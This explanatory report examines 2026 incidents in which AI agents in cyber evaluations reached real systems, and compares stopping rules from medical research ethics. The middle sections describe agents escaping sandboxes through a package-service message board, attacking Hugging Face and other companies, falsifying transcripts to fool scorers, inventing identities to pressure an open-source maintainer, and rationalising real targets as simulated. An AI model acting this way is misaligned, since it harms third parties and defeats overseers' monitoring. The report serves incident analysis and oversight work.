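# Changing or stopping a dangerous-capability evaluation when the testing causes harm

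## What is being tested, and how can the test itself do harm?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, to learn which protections the model needs. Most safety checks count bad behaviour as a failure, but in these tests the evaluators try to elicit it, so a model breaking into the target computer is a valid result. This makes it hard to tell when a test has gone wrong, because the most obvious warning sign, dangerous behaviour, is also what the test is meant to measure.

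In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno describes the test as measuring what a model enables a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. An alignment evaluation instead tests whether the system behaves as its developers and users intended. A model can do well on alignment and still be dangerous, for instance by obediently helping a criminal. Musheno also argues that even an impressive skill is dangerous only when it removes an obstacle on a credible path to harm. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, matters far more to a state that already has centrifuges than to a person at home without them.

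*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main testing methods. Some are sets of questions that are marked automatically, and others are tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps. In red-teaming, people or software try to make a system behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses before others do. An uplift study compares how well people do a hazardous or stand-in task with and without AI help. In the scheme AISI was then piloting, the automated tests came first and took a few days. Worrying results led to the slower methods, which involve people and can take weeks.

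### A cyber evaluation from task to score

Cyber tests show the parts of an evaluation well because the whole attack happens on computers. Their basic unit is the capture-the-flag challenge. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the version used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The model receives a fictional scenario, learns that a piece of secret information (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by any method that works. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which the attacker must chain many steps together. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to the takeover of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The attacker is an agent, meaning a model plus software that lets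 it run commands, read the results and try again without a person approving each step.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions around such a task in a July 2026 exercise that compared two ranges. AISI used reduced-safeguard models, which run without some of the filters and monitoring that protect the public version. For this exercise, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a test's effects. The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

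Every test also has a scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks it permits. Anything the system does beyond those is an out-of-scope action. In both of these 2026 cases, the evaluators left part of the scope unwritten. AISI did not specifically instruct its agents against deceiving people or using the open internet for other purposes, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Anthropic wrongly told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the prompt set no limit on where the model could look for the flag. US agencies have since adopted a definition that covers unwritten limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, October 2026 guidance from the standards body NIST and two security agencies treats significant uninstructed actions as a "control incident" if they compromise the operator's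 explicit or implicit limits on the task.

The evaluators then repeat the task, because a model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. Each attempt by a model at a task is called a run, and a single run is weak evidence of what the model can do. AISI's July exercise comprised 122 runs across seven models, and Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations for signs of internet access covered 141,006. Repetition makes the estimate of ability more precise, but it also gives rare misbehaviour more chances to occur. If an agent acts out of scope in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 122 runs is 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71%.

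The last part is the score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average is useful because it shows how close a model comes to finishing, even if it never does. Neither the completion rate nor the average shows how the model carried out the attack. AISI's ranges don't penalize actions that would set off security alerts, and the software in a capture-the-flag test checks only for the flag.

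### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

A test of the public version of a model measures the model and its filters together. If the model fails to attack a server, the evaluators cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. That matters because filters can fail and users find ways around them. AISI therefore asked developers in 2024 for a way to switch safeguards off, access to train the model further, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers also frequently give US government evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards. A test may remove only some safeguards. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training.

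Removing safeguards is one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. Evaluators also rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, and give it tools or extra attempts. They worry about under-elicitation, which means testing too weakly to reveal a capability the model has. That worry seems reasonable, because Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that AISI allowed per attempt, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. A newer version of the model, which AISI tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, though with so few attempts the rise could be partly luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

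Evaluations can also overstate ability. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will do this, which is why AISI keeps the two sets apart. A range without active defenders is also an easier target than many real networks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is still worse than a false alarm. They therefore want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

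Anthropic writes that running models without the public safeguards is safe only with appropriate containment, and that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Without them, preventing harm depends almost entirely on containment. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

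### Harmful output and harm caused

A harmful output is anything the system produces or does that demonstrates the capability, such as a working attack or a set of laboratory instructions. Harm caused is an effect on someone.

The same commands can be harmless in a range and harmful on a real company's server. Suppose an agent guesses a weak password, logs in to a server and copies a customer database. If the server is part of a range, the customer data is fictional, and the evaluators record a success, wipe the machine and start the next run. If the server belongs to a real company, an outsider now has its customers' details, and the company has to find the intrusion, change its credentials and perhaps warn those customers. Something similar happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, when models used weak passwords and other basic techniques on real organisations' systems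 during tests that Anthropic believed it had sealed off.

So a transcript of the run may not be enough to tell whether anyone was harmed. Ranges commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic points out, so a convincing company website in a transcript could be a prop or belong to a real company, and someone has to check where the traffic went. The score doesn't show whether there was harm either, because an agent can do damage while failing to find its flag, or complete every step of a sealed range without harming anyone. Under the US definition above, an uninstructed attack on a real system would seem to count as a control incident even if it fails, because the criterion is a broken limit rather than damage.

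Uplift studies keep output and harm apart by changing the task. No responsible researcher can have volunteers build a weapon, so the volunteers do something safe that draws on similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to express the result as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people working with the model, and H is the performance of people working with ordinary tools such as web search. If people get 10% of a task right without the model and 50% with it, U, the ratio of HAI to H, is 5. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a capability that did not exist before.

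The substitution makes the test less realistic. Musheno's CSIS guide cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. A good written protocol is a harmful output, but producing a virus from it still takes a lot of laboratory work.

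### Four routes from a test to a person

Even a careful design leaves ways for a test to hurt someone.

- The agent's actions reach third parties, people or organisations that a test affects without their having agreed to it. In AISI's July exercise, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.
- The study affects its participants, who have agreed to take part, for example by using or talking to the model. A volunteer in a study of persuasion might go home with a false belief that the model had argued for.
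- The work affects testers, the people, paid or volunteering, who elicit, read or grade harmful outputs. Someone who labels descriptions of abuse for weeks may become distressed.
- Hazardous material outlives the test. An agent in AISI's exercise left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them.

The examples for participants and testers are hypothetical; the other two happened. The ways a test can do harm depend on its method. An automated run has no participants, and an uplift study may not involve an agent that can reach a stranger's server. The material left after a test can be as simple as a text file, which may pose an information hazard (a risk that arises from true information becoming known or available). It can also be a model, and AISI warned in 2024 that evaluators' own work might produce systems more dangerous than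 the ones they started with.

There is a rough count of incidents affecting third parties. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, reports roughly 30 unauthorised actions disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The figure includes training as well as evaluation, and its author has a commercial interest in the subject, so it gives an order of magnitude at most. Alignment evaluations can also affect third parties. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff in October 2026, without gaining access to private data.

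### Who runs the tests, and what they can do about harm

Developers test their own models. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, when it began with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Developers also hire outside firms to build test environments and help run them, as Anthropic does with Irregular. Government institutes include AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which is now called CAISSI, with the extra letter standing for "super". Edwards reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. University researchers, such as Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also contribute, particularly to experiments with human subjects.

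When several of these organisations share one test, each can be wrong about what another has secured. Anthropic says the open connection in its evaluations came from a misunderstanding with Irregular.

When harm appears, or looks likely, whoever is in charge has four possible responses.

| Response | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amend | Change the method | AISI is adding checks that each task has a solution by the intended route |
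| Narrow | Cut the scope | AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default |
| Pause | Halt until conditions are met | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review turned up signs of internet access |
| Terminate | End for good | AISI ended every run of its July exercise within an hour of the alert |

Evaluators can settle part of this with a stopping rule, a condition, set before the test, under which the test halts. They also need to specify what they are stopping. AISI, for example, permanently ended its runs but kept its cyber testing programme, which it is now changing. A pause differs from a termination only if someone has said what would end the pause, and Anthropic did not do so in its July announcement.

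Each response can also make the test less informative. An agent without internet access cannot download the tools that a real attacker would have, so the same model may score lower on a safer test.

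## What happened when evaluations reached real people and organisations?

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that their cyber evaluations had affected outsiders. OpenAI linked its tests to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That news led Anthropic to search its old transcripts, where it found that its own models had also broken into real organisations. A few days later, AISI caught an agent trying to trick the maintainers of an open-source project. All three stopped their tests quickly once they understood what was happening, but by then the activity had gone on for days or had happened months before. Most of the delay came from not noticing the activity, but OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem three weeks earlier and let the test continue.

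### OpenAI's two chances to stop

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran it on models with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training could not reach files they needed. Some began leaving notes for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May agents had used that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about this message board or understand its significance.

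On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders then found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to the internet, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

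The decision of 27 June is partly understandable. The alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and a hacking test normally produces a lot of suspicious activity. But isolated agents should not have a message board, so the sandbox had already partly failed. The restart on 7 July relied on closing the routes OpenAI had found, which did little about agents that would look for new ones. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several of them.

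Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI system, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials. At that point nobody had connected the break-in to a test. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and concerned activity inside OpenAI. Responders linked the break-in to the test on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

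According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers during the intrusion and downloaded four private code repositories. In a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

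Hugging Face had already contained the attack on its own servers before OpenAI stopped the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. By the time OpenAI acted, the agents had turned to its own network, and the stop did end that activity. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the evaluation entirely the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, so stopping everything took ten days, compared with about one for the evaluation itself.

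### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic had received no alert or complaint when it began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure. That day it found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It did so on suspicion, a day before it confirmed the break-ins. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations. Anthropic reports that the two it could reach at first had not detected anything.

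The July account covered six runs out of 141,006. A later alignment assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, and a seventh run, from January. The four incidents were these:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of one evaluation, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it also deleted records.
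- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software registry. The code ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

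The first search missed the January case because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the screening flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January run appears to lie outside the original 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would not give a valid incident rate.

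The harm was discovered slowly even though there was time to intervene. Each of the seven runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around the 70th of its 1,881 actions and published the harmful code at around the 1,400th, so a person or program watching the run would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to end it before publication. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

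In the Mythos 5 case, the registry limited the damage without knowing that a test was under way. Its security systems removed the code after about an hour. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. If that is right, the code reached companies that were well prepared for it, although one of them still lost its credentials.

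### One fault at Irregular, several announcements

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in evaluations that Irregular had built. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI, another customer, about a similar problem. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models had to find hidden information in a simulated network and believed they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there to operate the site. Irregular paused the evaluations. OpenAI gives no date for the runs, so the delay between them and Irregular's notice is unknown.

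This is evidently the same fault as in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from a few of its customers attacked the same domain. Adding up the developers' announcements would therefore count one victim several times. The victim also fared worse than any single announcement suggests, because models from different developers broke into its poorly protected site.

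Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular ran. Irregular said in mid-August that every customer disclosure since 30 July referred to the same underlying issue, which would cover Meta's. Google didn't disclose its incident until September, so Irregular's statement doesn't establish whether that incident has the same cause. Until there is evidence either way, it seems best not to count Google's case as a separate incident.

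Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how many faults there were. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The accounts may be compatible, since Irregular writes mainly about the matching company name and mentions other problems with internet access only in general terms. But "one underlying issue" fits the attacks on that domain much better than it fits Mythos 5's code in a public registry.

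### AISI's stop within an hour

The out-of-scope actions in AISI's July exercise began on 25 July. AISI learned of them on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found a malicious code change that the agent had proposed to a real project. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run, isolated the machines involved and cut off internal access to its most capable models.

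The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of another file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

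A review of all 122 runs then found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5, which had 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35, took the other two, both in the same run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, so they are not separate incidents. Some agents also reused material that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so the runs weren't fully independent. For example, OpenAI says that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

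AISI's fast response is the best of the group, but it was partly luck. General network security raised the alert because of an unusual connection, not the agent's treatment of the maintainer. If the agent had used a more ordinary connection, the runs might have continued until they ended on their own.

### How long the harm went unnoticed

The table leaves out Meta and Google, whose cases may repeat the one in its third row.

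| Case | What the test measured | Who was affected | How someone noticed | Delay | Who stopped it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Finding and exploiting software weaknesses | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services | Hugging Face's own detection, then an OpenAI security alert | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert; 22 days from the alert of 27 June to the halt of 19 July, with a brief interruption in early July | Hugging Face on its servers; OpenAI at the source | ExploitGym, then all work with the main model |
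| Anthropic, in Irregular's environments | Capturing a flag in a simulated network | Three organisations in the first three incidents; further third parties in January | Review of old transcripts | About 3 months for the April cases, 7 for the January case | Anthropic | All its cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's environment | Capturing a flag in a simulated network | The website in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case | Irregular informed OpenAI | Unknown | Irregular | The affected evaluations |
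| AISI | Attack skill on two cyber ranges | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | Alert about unusual data transfers | Up to 3 days from the first action; 1 hour from the alert | AISI | Every run of the exercise, and access to its most capable models |

None of these discoveries came from a monitor built to watch the evaluation. Two came from ordinary network security, one from an audit prompted by a competitor's bad news, and one from a contractor. The affected organisations were also an unreliable source of warning. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but the first two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs.

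The known cases probably undercount the problem, because people find such incidents by looking for them and many evaluators may not have looked. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring about METR's tests, but Anthropic's first scan missed a case.

### Five explanations, and how far each one goes

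Open internet access is the most obvious cause, and switching it off would have prevented most of these cases. AISI allowed it on purpose, and Irregular's environments had it by mistake. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this is hard to dispute. The largest case would still have happened, because OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that the sandbox depended on.

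Unclear scope made the incidents worse. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Irregular points out that the instructions in its name-clash scenario included the target's internal addresses, but giving a model those addresses does not forbid it to look elsewhere. AISI's agents went beyond the range even though their prompt was stricter. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet.

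Anthropic later tested how much a clear rule helps. It replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points near harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next move, 40% of the time when three of its turns came in between, and never without the message. A written scope therefore helps, but a rule at the start of a run that lasts for hundreds of turns may lose much of its effect. However, the replays started after the model had committed to a plan, and a rule it read at the very beginning might have kept it from making one.

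Almost every account includes broken or near-impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In several of Anthropic's runs, the model could not reach its simulated target, and in some of AISI's, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This makes sense, because an agent that can easily finish its task has no reason to look elsewhere. But AISI warns that this explanation is incomplete, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed.

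The lack of a way to stop seems to be part of the same problem. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks, and Anthropic's January model apparently would have stopped if it had had a way to. Many of OpenAI's agents had the correct flag days before the attack ended, but they kept going because they had concluded from the benchmark's public documentation that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's internal scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

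Late monitoring let the harm continue but did not cause it. Irregular argues that monitoring is harder than it sounds, because a hacking test is full of behaviour that ordinary security tools would flag. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, which leaves little time for careful reading.

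Better monitors would probably help, but a model can mislead them. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the old incidents, the live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. In OpenAI's case, the records were suspect. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to fool the scorer.

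The last explanation, and the most disputed, is the behaviour of the models. Irregular does not think its incident shows anything notable about any particular model, since the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. This seems right about the model's capability, but a model can still be at fault for attacking an easy target.

OpenAI also revised its account of its models' behaviour. In July, it described them as extremely focused on finding solutions to the test, which they tried to take from Hugging Face's database. By late August, it listed four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI's July account of the motive. They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly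 to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had the flags. They add that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It reasoned that the prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, so they took the real systems they encountered to be part of the exercise. On this view, the models acted reasonably on a false belief that the evaluators had given them.

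By 31 August, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation, which still included a failure of operational security. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to achieve a narrow goal. Anthropic still held that the set-up had contributed, because a false statement about internet access could lead a model to doubt that anything it saw was real.

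In the later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The main evidence comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of computer output from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but did not use that ability while pursuing its goal.

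A second experiment tested whether the model's belief that the internet was fake affected its behaviour. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-scope action stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, out-of-scope action should have become less common. When Anthropic stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route again, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

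These experiments make the July account hard to defend for Mythos 5, but they have weaknesses. Another AI model graded most of the answers, and in the longer replays a Claude model also invented the computer's responses. The replays began partway through a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Opus 4.7 is a different case. It correctly identified its target as a real company and assumed that the company was in scope. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a better prompt might have prevented that incident even without a better model.

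The change of explanation matters for the decision to stop. Evaluators can fix a bad connection and carry on if that is the only cause. But if the model will also disregard evidence that it is harming someone, that problem will remain the next time containment fails.

### One model stopped, out of three

In its July account, Anthropic took some comfort from how the three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 suspected early on that it was using the real internet, noted that its plan would then be a real attack, and talked itself out of the idea. The internal research model realised that the system it had broken into had no connection with the exercise, and stopped unprompted. This model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but cautioned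 that the cases were not a controlled comparison.

The caution was justified. The three models had different tasks and saw different evidence, so the newest one might have stopped because its evidence was clearer. The sample is also tiny. Even if the three cases were independent draws from the same test, with one stop in three the exact 95% confidence interval for the true stopping rate would run from about 1% to 91%. Anthropic was also searching for break-ins, so a model that recognised a real target early and left it alone would not have appeared among the incidents.

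The later assessment gave further reason to doubt the encouraging interpretation. When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript, the model continued the attack on most of the alternative paths, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic also describes this model as roughly as capable as Mythos 5, so the two behaved differently despite having similar skill.

A simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario provides somewhat better evidence. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. This suggests improvement, although the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The trend does not hold across developers. On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations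 more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What independent reviewers have examined

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. The main exception is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI set those limits. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process.

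METR wants later reviews to go deeper. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week investigation of all four of its incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. AISI announced in August that it also intended to work with METR, and on 23 October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project.

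These reviews deal mainly with why the models acted as they did. Outsiders have scrutinised the human decisions less, and the review of the Hugging Face attack did not assess how OpenAI handled it. So far, only OpenAI has publicly explained why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and why the company restarted its tests on 7 July.

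## What do research-ethics rules require when a study starts to do harm?

Medicine has had written rules for stopping a harmful study since 1947. Under these rules, researchers may act at once against an immediate danger but need approval before they add risk, a procedure AI evaluators could also use. However, nearly all of the rules protect people who agreed to take part in a study, and the people harmed in the 2026 incidents had not agreed to take part in one.

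### The duty to be ready to stop

*The Nuremberg Code* lists ten conditions for acceptable research, set out by the judges who convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Under point 9, the subject (the rules' usual word for a participant) may end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. Under point 10, the scientist in charge must be prepared to end it at any stage if they have "probable cause to believe" that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

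Point 10 sets a fairly low bar for stopping, because the scientist needs good reason to expect harm, not proof, and nobody has to have suffered yet. Anthropic halted on suspicion in this way in July, although the people at risk were outside the experiment. Point 9 doesn't help such people, because an open-source maintainer, for example, cannot end an experiment without knowing that it is under way.

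The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and most recently revised in 2024, requires researchers to monitor, assess and document the risks throughout a study. If they find that the risks outweigh the potential benefits, or if they have conclusive proof of the outcome, they must assess whether to continue, modify or immediately stop the study, but the Declaration does not require them to stop.

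The rule about conclusive proof suits AI evaluations well, because continuing a study that has already answered its question exposes people to risk without benefit. OpenAI could have ended many of its runs on that ground alone, since the agents already had the flag and continuing would have revealed little more about the tasks.

Paragraph 17 of the WMA's Declaration of Helsinki also counts benefits to outsiders but not risks to them. It compares the risks to people involved in the research with the benefits to them and to others who have the condition under study.

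### What researchers may change without asking

The Common Rule, which many US federal departments share, turns these duties into a procedure. Its text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, gives the main role to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people that approves a study before it begins. Researchers must then follow the approved plan and get the board's approval before changing it, unless the change is "necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". The board can also suspend or terminate its approval if researchers break its requirements, or if the study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". Because the harm need only be "associated" with the study, the board can act before anyone has proved that the study caused it.

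Hospitals and universities apply these rules strictly. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) counts even a deletion from a study document as a change. After an emergency change, the lead researcher must promptly inform the review board, which decides whether the modified study is consistent with participants' continued welfare. According to UW–Madison IRB's *Changes to Eliminate an Apparent Immediate Hazard to Subjects*, the board may treat an unnecessary emergency change as noncompliance.

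Sometimes a new risk requires a different consent form but poses no immediate hazard. HHS, the US health department, told a federal cancer-trials programme in correspondence that the board must approve the new form before researchers use it, and that they cannot enrol anyone new until then. This pauses enrolment but not necessarily the whole study.

Britain has a similar exception for medicine trials, called an urgent safety measure. *Clinical trials for medicines*, by the medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains that the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) and the investigator may protect participants from an immediate hazard before telling anyone. For example, if one hospital has a much higher death rate than the others, they can suspend recruitment there the same day. The sponsor should phone the regulator within 3 days, and ideally within 24 hours. According to the Health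 Research Authority, written notice is due within 7 calendar days of the measure; until 28 April 2026, the limit was 3 days. The regulator then decides whether the change qualifies as an urgent safety measure. If it does, the sponsor should apply for formal approval of the change within two weeks of first informing the regulator.

Other important changes, called "substantial modifications", need approval from both the regulator and an ethics committee before they take effect, according to Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026). Some modifications qualify for a faster route, in which approval is automatic unless reviewers raise concerns within 14 calendar days, according to HRA's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force*.

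The two kinds of change deserve different treatment because researchers can often recover the time and data lost to a needless stop, but continuing when they should have stopped can harm a participant's health. Researchers are usually the first to see danger, so they should be able to act on it. They also want results, which makes them poor judges of whether the study should take more risk.

The exception covers only immediate hazards, so a sensible precaution against a remote danger still needs the board's approval. Stopping can also cause harm, as when a patient suddenly loses a drug that was working. Similarly, evaluators who wipe a misbehaving agent's machine may destroy the only record of whom it attacked.

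None of these rules was written for AI agents, but their logic carries over fairly easily:

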